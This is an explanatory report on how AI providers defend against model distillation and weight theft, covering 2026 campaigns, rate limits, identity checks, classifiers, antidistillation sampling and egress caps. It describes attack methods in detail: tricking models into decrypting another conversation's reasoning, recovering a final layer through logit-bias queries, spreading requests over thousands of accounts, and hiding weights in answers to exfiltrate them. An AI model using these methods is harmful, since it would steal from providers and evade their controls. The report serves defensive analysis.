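An attacker can evade some of the signs in the first recommendation by letting new accounts sit idle or increasing their use slowly. The delay still helps the provider a little because it makes each account more expensive. Correct identification matters more when the provider alters answers than when it bans accounts, because a customer who wrongly receives slightly worse answers may never find out, while a wrongly banned customer can complain.

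*Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, an article in the Russian outlet The Insider, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing data on copying attempts in April 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If one company wrongly flags a customer, sharing that data may lead the others to suspect the customer too.

None of the three actions deals well with a method described in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), in which model developers can buy chat logs from outside services that use American models. The people who wrote the prompts were legitimate users, so no check on accounts would have caught this.

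### The replies, and what outsiders can check

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* reports that the ministry also objected to security agencies intervening on behalf of private commercial interests.

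The ministry had taken a similar line in July, when it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that companies in both countries commonly distil models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The September reply, as Xinhua reported it, addresses only whether distillation is normal, not the separate question of whether the accounts were fraudulent.

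The companies have said less. None of the three laboratories had responded to Anthropic's February claims when TechInformed published its report. After the advisory, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its article carried by Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

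Moonshot had denied an earlier accusation, made in July by the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, that it had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 model to build its own Kimi K3. It credited changes to K3's architecture, according to The Insider's *Китайские власти пообещали ответные меры на угрозы США наказать разработчиков Kimi K3*. One of its employees, Randy Xian, pointed out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Two weeks is far too short to train such a model from scratch on Fable's answers, but the dates don't rule out using a smaller number of them in the last stage of training.

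Outsiders can check little of the case against the companies. Anthropic's February post gives totals and describes its signals, but omits request logs, network addresses and account records. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these laboratories and uses the findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Shen reports that the July accusation was criticised for its lack of evidence by AI experts, who also said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

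The advisory is more specific, so readers can check parts of it against public dates. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies date R1 to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates do not fit as written. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, but nobody needed a false account to use that model because anyone could download its weights from OpenAI. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the details of the lists.

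K3's answers are another source of evidence. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed them statistically and found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of them. Other researchers can repeat this test. The result suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, which could have come from fraudulent accounts, purchased chat logs or ordinary web pages. Anthropic is still the only source for the account numbers.

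### Verified access for sensitive capabilities

Providers can raise p directly by asking for proof of identity. OpenAI announced in 2025 that organisations would have to verify themselves before using its latest models. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that developers would need a government photo ID from a permitted country and proof that they belonged to the organisation. Forrester thought one aim was to tie each developer to a single organisation. If each ID works only once, an attacker needs a new person for every fake organisation.

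The check verifies the organisation but not each user, a gap the analyst Avivah Litan pointed out to IT Brew (2025). The provider sees a verified company with a thousand employees as one identity, but any employee might misuse the company's access or lose a key.

OpenAI applies stricter checks to its cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and that OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they work in cyber defence. OpenAI's help pages list Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red among the current tiers. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, the defensive work they plan and the account they will use. OpenAI weighs these details against the risk and does not approve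 requests automatically.

Individual applicants for OpenAI's trusted cyber access go through a government ID check and a bank-style "know your customer" check. Since 1 September 2026 they must also log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A passkey is a key pair that works only with the website it was created for, so a fake login page cannot capture anything useful. Members without a passkey, including those who lose their device, can still use ChatGPT but drop back to the standard level of model access. Authorisation therefore depends on the strength of authentication as well as on identity.

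These programmes put researchers' privacy at risk. A provider that checks passports must either store sensitive documents or rely on another company that does, and both are attractive targets for attackers. Verification also links a researcher's legal name to a log of their queries, which may include unpublished flaws in a client's software. A separate verifier can partly address these risks by checking the documents and giving the provider only a result and a random identifier. The verifier must then also prevent anyone from enrolling twice, or the provider loses its protection against Sybil attacks.

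Verification also excludes honest people. A list of permitted countries shuts out every researcher elsewhere, while a well-funded laboratory can hire someone with the right passport. Independent researchers may have no employer to confirm their work. A provider could let universities and professional bodies vouch for them, but Douceur's result on vouching applies here too, because a fake institution can vouch for any number of fake researchers. The provider would need to limit how many people each institution can sponsor, and withdraw an institution's right to sponsor if those people abused their access. Exclusion does less harm when the provider verifies users only for a few sensitive functions and leaves its ordinary models open, as OpenAI does with members who fail the passkey requirement.

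Resale is harder to prevent, since a verified customer who runs a relay passes every check. Verification can still make a ban more serious, because a security professional whom a provider bans by name may lose a tool needed for work, while the operator of a proxy network can replace a banned account for the price of another false identity. Providers can also look for use that does not fit the stated purpose, or for more activity than one person could produce. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the added checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work together with its other safeguards.

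Identity verification is more effective when an attacker needs many identities. Copying a model's abilities through low-volume accounts took thousands of them, and recruiting thousands of real people with valid passports would be slow, expensive and hard to keep secret. A criminal who wants help with one break-in needs only one verified account, which a single corrupt or careless member could provide. Identity checks are therefore a stronger barrier to bulk extraction than to the single serious misuse that programmes such as Daybreak are meant to prevent.

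## Limiting what a client can learn from the answers

A client that passes every identity check can still copy a model's abilities from its answers. The provider can limit how many answers the client gets and how much each one reveals.

### How a rate limit counts requests

Many gateways enforce rate limits with a token bucket. (These tokens are permits to send a request, not pieces of words.) Each account has a bucket that holds at most b permits, and the gateway adds r permits per minute until the bucket is full. Every request uses up one permit, and the gateway refuses or delays requests while the bucket is empty. In t minutes, an account that starts with a full bucket can send at most:

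b + rt requests

The burst size b lets a legitimate program send several requests at once, and the refill rate r sets its long-run pace. With b = 60 and r = 1 per minute, one account can send 1,500 requests in its first day. At that pace, a distiller who wants a million answers would need almost two years. But n accounts have n buckets, so together they can send n(b + rt) requests in t minutes. A thousand accounts could collect the million answers in under 16 hours.

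Two other campaigns stayed even further below any workable per-account limit than the one Anthropic attributed to Xiaomi. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July 2026, or four per user. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a proxy network of 5,380 accounts through which, according to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed its customers' requests to Claude. The network carried almost 300,000 requests in ten days, or about six per account per day.

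Linked accounts can share one bucket. If OpenAI had linked all 4,000 users in advance and given them one bucket of the size above, they could have sent 2,940 requests in those two days instead of 16,000. But if OpenAI had missed just 100 of the accounts, those 100, each with its own bucket, could have sent 294,000 requests, many times more than the entire campaign needed. A group limit therefore works only if the provider finds nearly all the accounts. Anthropic compared DeepSeek's synchronised traffic to load balancing, which spreads work over many machines, and software that does this can easily shift requests to accounts that are not yet blocked.

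The wording of requests can help link accounts that share no address or bank card. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. The prompt looks harmless on its own but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

An attacker can't raise a service-wide limit by opening more accounts. But the limit must be high enough for all the honest users, so a campaign of 16,000 requests will never reach it. If the provider sets it low, an attacker can use up the shared allowance and shut everyone else out. Service-wide limits make more sense for outputs that few customers need, such as token probabilities.

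Providers can count output tokens as well as requests, because one request may ask for a single word and another for twenty pages of worked solutions. A client trying to distill the model usually wants the longer outputs.

### How much one answer reveals

A rate limit is useless if an attacker needs only a few answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They studied online services that let customers query small prediction models and returned a confidence score with each prediction. One common type of model, logistic regression, computes its score as:

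score = σ(w·x + β)

Here x is a list of d input values, w holds the d weights, β is a constant, and σ is a fixed function that anyone can reverse. Each score therefore gives the attacker one linear equation, and d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for the weights and the constant. A model with 20 inputs takes 21 queries. The researchers demonstrated their attacks on services run by Amazon and BigML. Withholding the confidence scores made extraction harder, but it was still possible from the predictions alone.

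Nobody has publicly recovered all the billions of weights in a production language model by solving equations, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) shows how to recover one layer. The last layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand, so the lists of scores can vary in only h independent directions. An attacker who collects more than h of these lists can count the directions, which reveals h, and then work out the matrix up to a change of coordinates. For less than $20, the attack recovered the final layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The paper estimates that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

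OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let clients make chosen tokens more likely. The researchers combined the two features to bring one token after another into the returned list. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after learning of the attack. The researchers suggested, among other remedies, blocking requests that use both features. They had also found a slower version of the attack that needed no probabilities, so, as in 2016, removing detail from the answers raised the number of queries needed but did not make extraction impossible. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, the API returned no token probabilities for it, and the company hid the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

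The final layer is a small part of a model, and nobody can run the model with it alone. Distillation instead copies a model's abilities. The legal research group LawAI objects to calling this theft, because the model remains a black box to the distiller and copyright does not cover what the distiller copies. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) mentions authorised uses of distillation, including making smaller versions of a developer's own models and versions adapted to fields such as the life sciences.

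The number of answers a distillation campaign collects is weak evidence of how much it gained, which also depends on what the answers contain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls this number a crude measure of impact, because researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly make the student model worse.

### Why distillers want the reasoning

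Suppose a distiller asks a model to find a flaw in a program. The answer names the faulty line and suggests a repair. The reasoning also shows which files the model opened, which possible flaws it ruled out, and what led it to that line. A student model trained on the reasoning can imitate each step instead of having to discover a way to get there from the answer alone.

Anthropic calls these transcripts the most valuable kind of data for a distiller, in a post quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study of how much extra cyber capability a student model gains from a teacher model's exact reasoning. The teacher produced training data from coding and defensive security work for copies of one pretrained student model. The baseline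 student saw what a customer normally sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of tools. The other student had access to the exact reasoning.

The students first learned to reproduce the teacher's text through supervised fine-tuning. They then went through a lighter round of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for its successes. After the first stage, the student with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. After the second, it stayed ahead only with the most computing power tested and lost to the baseline student with less, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Neither outlet gives the students' scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

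OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyber capability. The result at high computing power supports this, since someone attacking a valuable target would probably pay for more computing. However, the baseline student also learned from the teacher, and it did better with less computing power. Hiding the exact reasoning reduces the benefit of distillation, but a distiller with enough accounts can still collect answers and summaries.

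Hiding the reasoning also disadvantages customers. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an agent is doing. He concedes that the reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent is going astray, and that someone who sees it can stop the agent before it destroys something. A summary may omit that sign. The provider can monitor the full text itself, but customers must then trust it to notice problems in their systems. Verified customers with high-risk agents have a good case for seeing more of the reasoning than the general public does.

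### How encrypted reasoning got out

A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI encrypts this reasoning and sends it to the client, which can't read it but returns it with each new request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it.

In July 2026, the operators of the extraction campaign took encrypted blocks from one conversation and asked the model in another conversation to decrypt them and write them out. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, they never broke the encryption or entered a database. The encryption stopped clients from reading a block, but the system did not check strictly enough where the block came from. OpenAI later closed a route that let anyone who had obtained another user's block recover its contents.

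According to Tom's Hardware, the requests were "not necessarily successful", and OpenAI published no success rate. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign. OpenAI attributed a core cluster to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the activity was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution.

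Independent researchers provided better evidence that the weakness was real by finding it in the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, describes tests from early July in which they gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers could no longer reproduce the same attacks after the providers acknowledged the report.

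A provider can fix this weakness by binding each block to its context. When the gateway encrypts the reasoning, it can include a code that depends on the account, the model and the conversation so far. When a block comes back, the gateway recalculates the code and discards the block if the codes differ. In GPT-6.2, OpenAI ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. OKdiario reports that if a client rewrites an earlier message, the system drops the reasoning that followed, and older models with weaker protections can no longer read it.

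Binding does not stop a client from asking for the reasoning within its own conversation, so the provider also has to check what the model writes. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests and uses classifiers to check prompts, the model's text, and the data it passes to tools. A client that runs the tool itself sees that data, so the model could reveal its reasoning there while the visible answer looked normal. OpenAI also added a check that holds back streamed text that might expose reasoning.

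### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic introduced its defences between August and October 2026 and described them in a post on 12 October. The French technology site KultureGeek reports that API accounts created since 31 August can no longer change certain parts of the earlier conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older Claude models can't read the newer models' reasoning. For Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the resulting reasoning.

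The August date leaves older accounts with more freedom to edit a conversation, which may make them more valuable to thieves and resellers. Anthropic probably made the exception because developers edit past messages for ordinary purposes, such as shortening a long conversation. The French site Clubic reports that several developers had to rewrite their software to fit the new restrictions.

Anthropic also added a two-stage classifier to detect direct and indirect attempts to obtain the full reasoning, including requests to translate it into another language. In a typical two-stage design, a classifier that uses little compute examines every request and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. If the first stage flags 2% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirms 5% of those, the system blocks only 0.1% of honest requests. But an attack gets through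 if either stage misses it, so if each stage catches 95% of the attacks that reach it, the two together catch about 90%.

Anthropic says internal and external testers attacked the classifier and that the company then fixed the weaknesses they found. The classifier covers Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic plans to add it to any future model powerful enough to attract distillers, but less advanced models do not necessarily have it. This gap matters because a client can switch to an older Claude model, as Zhipu did in the case described earlier.

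The remaining measures make attempts more expensive. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. Under the token-bucket formula, an account with b = 60 and r = 1 that is banned after two hours can send at most 180 requests, so a million answers would take about 5,600 accounts. These would cost roughly $280,000 at $50 for each accepted identity, but only $5,600 at $1. Just Security reports that in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

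Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, but only where it believes the filter's error rate is below 0.1%. Charging stops attackers from testing thousands of wordings for free, unless they are using a stolen key. In that case the key's owner gets the bill, so a provider that charges for blocked requests should refund customers who report a theft.

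### The companies' own results

The results below all come from the companies' own measurements, and no independent auditor has confirmed them.

| Company | Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Success of attacks on reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | Success of attacks on reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted | Not published | 10 to 100 times lower |
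| Anthropic | Honest requests wrongly blocked | Not published | Under 0.1% |

OpenAI's figures come from a test in which six attacking models adapted their prompts to the system's responses, which is much better than replaying old attacks, as explained earlier. The test compared GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Because both the model and the safeguards changed, the test does not show how much each contributed to the difference in results. OpenAI has also been adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra.

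An attacker needs about two attempts on average to obtain one piece of reasoning at a success rate of 54%, and 500 at a rate of 0.2%. If each attempt costs ten cents, the price of one success rises from about 19 cents to $50. This assumes that all attempts are equally likely to succeed, but an average of 0.2% could also mean that one technique in 500 works every time, and an attacker who found it could keep reusing it. OpenAI would therefore tell outsiders more by publishing the success rate of the best attack alongside the average.

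Anthropic measured real traffic and said that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" had fallen by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Real traffic includes human operators with money at stake, whom a laboratory test can't fully imitate. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the count would fall whether distillers gave up or found a method its systems did not recognise. They may also have moved to another company's model or a less careful reseller.

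Anthropic describes the system as "roughly as robust" as the one that prevents Claude from helping to build biological weapons. KultureGeek reports that the company has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences, and Clubic reports that it doesn't know how long they will hold. Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, which makes it less likely that the company is merely advertising, though outsiders can't check this figure either.

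Even at the lower end, a tenfold reduction would seriously hinder a distiller who needs a very large collection of reasoning, but it would matter much less to one who needs a small set of excellent examples for the last stage of training. The published figures measure only the amount taken, not how much a student model could still learn from the remainder.

### What a 0.1% error rate means

At an error rate of 0.1%, a classifier wrongly blocks 10,000 of every 10 million honest requests. Anthropic claims a rate below this, so 10,000 is an upper limit if the claim is correct. Whether most alarms are correct also depends on how common attacks are. The table assumes that the classifier catches 90% of attacks.

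| Assumed attacks per 10 million honest requests | Attacks caught | Honest requests blocked | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (one per 1,000) | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| 100 (one per 100,000) | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both rows. When attacks are common, an alarm is nearly as likely to be right as wrong, but when they are rare, more than 99 in 100 alarms are raised against honest customers. A defence that drives attackers away therefore lowers the share of alarms that are correct.

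A provider can improve on this by combining the alarm with other evidence. Suppose the provider has already used links between accounts to identify a suspicious group, in which 1,000 of every 10,000 requests are attacks. The same classifier would catch 900 of the attacks and wrongly block 9 of the 9,000 honest requests, so 99% of the alarms would be correct. The provider could then reasonably restrict the group. An alarm on an account with no other warning signs justifies blocking the request, but not banning the account.

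Repeated alarms are weaker evidence of misuse than they seem, because false alarms depend on the content of a user's work. If they were random, only about one honest account in 6,600 would set off three or more in 100 requests. But a researcher who studies how models explain themselves may trigger several a day, and a rule that automatically bans an account after three alarms would mostly remove people like this.

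Heavy users are also more likely to encounter false blocks. An AI agent can send 1,000 requests in a month. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, 63% of customers sending that many would get at least one false block. Most could retry, but a block in the middle of a long automated task may waste hours of work. The charge for blocked requests is probably a smaller problem. At an assumed five cents each, 10,000 false blocks would cost honest customers $500 in total.

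An earlier system gives some idea of how low 0.1% is. In 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers that blocked dangerous questions, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reports that the classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would be 38,000 extra refusals on 10 million requests. The newer claim is much more ambitious, although the two figures are not directly comparable because some of those refusals may have been justified.

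### Altering answers instead of blocking them

The American security agencies advise providers to alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, advice that eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* summarises as "targeted changes to responses". The main attraction is that the client gets no refusal to learn from. A distiller might collect answers for weeks before finding out that they had harmed the student model, and might not suspect the provider even then, because copied answers sometimes make a student worse anyway.

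*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) presents a way of doing this to reasoning text. A language model normally chooses each new token according to the probabilities it has calculated. The method adds a second term, and chooses each token with a probability proportional to:

exp(log p / τ + λΔ)

Here p is the model's ordinary probability for the token, and τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Δ estimates how much training on that token would harm a student. The researchers calculate it with a smaller stand-in model, since they can't know which student the distiller will train. The provider sets λ. At zero, the text is unchanged, and higher values make the text more harmful to students but also more likely to contain oddities.

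The researchers tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems. In one comparison, the teacher answered 80% of the problems correctly under both ordinary and altered sampling. A student trained on the ordinary text scored 62%, while one trained on the altered text scored about 45%. These figures come from a talk, also titled *Antidistillation Sampling*, hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Most of the altered text looked reasonable, but fragments of computer code appeared in problems about schoolchildren and money. The speaker accepted that a distiller could probably get round the method by filtering the text.

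This method suits a provider that shows its model's reasoning. A provider that hides the reasoning can alter only the summary and the answer, and the customer is paying for the answer. A stray line may do no harm in a hidden calculation, but it could break a finished program.

Hostile clients are also better able than honest ones to protect themselves from wrong answers. A distiller can mix in questions with known answers, send the same question from several accounts and compare the replies, or run the code and keep only what works. An honest customer who trusts the model may do none of this. The distiller therefore discards errors that are easy to detect, while the honest customer may use them. Errors that are hard to detect harm both.

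By the figures in the earlier table, a provider that received 100 attacks per 10 million honest requests and altered every flagged answer would send 90 altered answers to attackers and 10,000 to honest customers. A customer who does not notice a subtly wrong answer may put it into a medical database or a bridge design. If the provider wrongly suspected an outside evaluator's account, the evaluator would publish results for a model that nobody else was using.

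Deliberately giving an account incorrect answers is hard to justify on suspicion alone. A safer option is to give suspected accounts less detail, such as shorter summaries and no token probabilities, while keeping the answers correct. This makes the answers somewhat less useful for training another model, though it also inconveniences honest customers. Before altering the correctness of answers, a provider should have several independent signs that the account belongs to a distillation campaign. It should also disclose the practice in its terms and record every altered answer, so that it can warn the customer if the suspicion proves wrong.

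## Isolating the weights and capping outgoing data

Someone who copies the weights can bypass any controls on the model's answers, so developers keep the weights in an isolated store and limit how fast data can leave it.

### The isolated store

A developer may have copies of a model's weights on the training cluster, on dozens of inference servers, in a backup, and with a team that studies the model. An intruder needs only the least protected copy, so RAND urged developers to centralise them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its cloud storage rules block anyone from writing weights outside its security perimeter. This stops both careless employees and intruders who want to copy the file somewhere convenient to collect it.

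Encryption at rest scrambles the stored weights, so someone who steals a disk or downloads a backup can't use them without the key. It does not stop an intruder on the inference server, which has to decrypt the weights to compute answers. Encryption in use reduces this risk by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, which blocks the host computer from reading its memory. That would stop an attacker who controls the host's operating system, or a cloud administrator with full rights over it. Thiergart and colleagues require this in their SL5 draft but say current chips don't meet the requirement. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the memory isolation depends on a trusted execution environment (a hardware-isolated area) in the host's processor, and commercial chip makers don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks.

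The store also needs a narrow interface that accepts a prompt and returns an answer but has no command for reading the weights file. This stops clients and most employees from copying the weights, and it stops an attacker who has taken over one of those employees' accounts. Every extra function weakens this protection because an attacker could use that function too. Examples include exporting the model's internal signals for research and opening a command line on the server to fix a fault.

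Developers can require two-person approval for people who still need direct access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's authorisation. The permission then expires automatically. With this system, one corrupt employee or stolen account is not enough to gain access, but two colluding employees are, and so is one corrupt employee with an inattentive colleague. Anthropic has seen similar inattention among staff who review many of the commands its coding agent proposes. The company judges this review weak against even simple disguises, probably because reviewers almost never see anything malicious.

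A software allow-list lets a machine run only programs that the developer has approved, which stops malware, including any copying tool an intruder brings. Anthropic applies its list to employees' devices. The SL5 draft would require one on the machines that hold the weights, where all code must pass tests and carry a valid signature. An attacker may still misuse approved software. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone could combine individually permitted operations in a way that leaks data, and that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

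### The argument for an egress cap

If all these measures fail, an attacker controls a machine holding the decrypted weights but still has to get them past the cap on outgoing data. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) sets out the argument for such a cap in detail, though Greenblatt says many people had the idea independently.

The first premise is that weights are large. A stolen password list can leave a network in a second, but a model with 1.8 trillion parameters (learned numbers), stored at 16 bits each, takes up 3.6 terabytes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts the weights of a frontier model at hundreds of gigabytes or more.

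Answers are much smaller than the model's weights. Ten pages of English text take about 30 kilobytes, so the 3.6-terabyte model is as large as 120 million ten-page answers.

The remaining premise is that a cap is simple to enforce. A device can count bytes without interpreting them, so disguising the file as something else doesn't help an attacker. Greenblatt suggests placing one very basic machine, perhaps without an operating system, between the inference servers and the outside world. Such a machine would be simple enough to analyse completely, as Anderson wanted the reference monitor to be.

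If all three premises hold, stealing the 3.6-terabyte file at 10 gigabytes a day takes 360 days, even if the thief uses the entire allowance and customers get nothing. The cap only delays the theft, so the thief will still get the model if nobody is looking for an intruder.

Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that a cap could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without such a guarantee. He said that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post. He also noted that a cap would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, or an intruder from secretly using the model inside the data centre.

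### Anthropic's controls since May 2025

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the tier of protection Anthropic applies to models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated it for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, before determining whether the model needed it. The cap on outgoing data was one of more than 100 new controls. Anthropic called the cap "preliminary" and more experimental than the rest, which mostly followed established practice.

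The company expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before being noticed, so they were evidently not that low yet. It said that setting limits had already made it better at detecting and responding to attacks, because its engineers had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Unusual use of bandwidth could also trigger a block.

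ASL-3 covers criminal groups, terrorists, hacktivists, corporate espionage teams, ordinary insiders, and state programmes that attack broadly instead of targeting Anthropic. It excludes state programmes that do target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore doesn't cover the people best placed to steal the weights, although two-person approval makes it harder for one of them to do so.

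The February 2026 risk report keeps these exclusions and says that defending against such attackers would require more investment in security than Anthropic had yet made. It claims that the egress controls make a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable", which is more modest than the 2025 goal. It also lists measures against stolen credentials. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject valid credentials if the request comes from outside an approved network.

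Neither account gives the size of the cap or how long Anthropic would take to notice a theft. Withholding these figures makes sense because a thief could plan around them, but it also keeps outsiders from judging how much protection the cap provides.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows that the company changed its mind about stricter isolation during 2026. In May, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, it had built prototype environments for its main workflows under extreme security practices, though without matching physical security. The prototypes were mainly meant to measure the loss of productivity. The company also planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

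### Limits built into hardware

An intruder who gains administrator rights can often change a limit that is enforced only in software. The SL5 draft therefore requires a hardware limit on all data leaving a Weight Enclave, the isolated network segment that contains all machines with direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to hold "even if attempts go undetected", and treat monitoring as an addition to it.

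The draft explicitly assumes that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and says organisations need other controls where this is not the case. It sets no numerical limit on outgoing data, leaving each organisation to choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

Much of the draft's advice is about staying within the limit on outgoing data. Systems that need a lot of data, such as those that study the model's internals, go inside the enclave. Software shrinks outputs before they leave, for example by removing the model's reasoning or combining many results into one. The enclave may also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside carry out.

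The SL5 network has no public customers, so the draft does not show that a public service could work this way. The cap would apply to traffic from the developer's own researchers and AI systems, and the developer can control the volume of that traffic much more easily than the volume from millions of customers.

### Estimating how long a theft would take

Brown and colleagues estimate how quickly a thief could take the weights through a public API. Their attacker already controls the inference server but has no physical access to it. The provider blocks outgoing traffic that doesn't look like a normal answer, so the attacker has to hide the weights in answers to the fake accounts described earlier. The number of days this takes is:

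T = M·c / (E·N·s)

- M is the size of the weights in bits.
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression, so 16-fold compression means c = 1/16.
- E is the number of bits the service sends to each account per day.
- N is the number of accounts the attacker uses each day.
- s is the share of an answer's bits that can carry hidden data.

If the provider has a fixed chance p of detecting the attack on any given day, the chance that the attacker finishes undetected is:

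(1 − p)^T

For a model roughly the size of GPT-4, the paper assumes M = 28.8 trillion bits, up to 200,000 accounts, s of up to 0.1 and p = 0.001. A user who receives ten pages of text a day accounts for 240,000 bits. At the upper values, the attacker can smuggle out 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day. Stealing the uncompressed weights then takes 28.8 trillion ÷ 4.8 billion = 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, and the chance of success is 0.999^6000, about 0.2%. With 16-fold compression, the theft takes 375 days and the chance of success is 69%.

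Richer media shorten the theft far more than compression does. The table applies the same formula to the paper's four kinds of service.

| What an average user receives each day | Full weights | Chance of success | 16-fold compression | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 375 days | 69% |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 7.4 days | 99% |
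| The above and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 99% | 9 hours | Over 99.9% |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | Over 99.9% | 14 minutes | Over 99.9% |

The paper says compression could cut the time a theft takes from months to days. The table shows this reduction in the row for one image a day.

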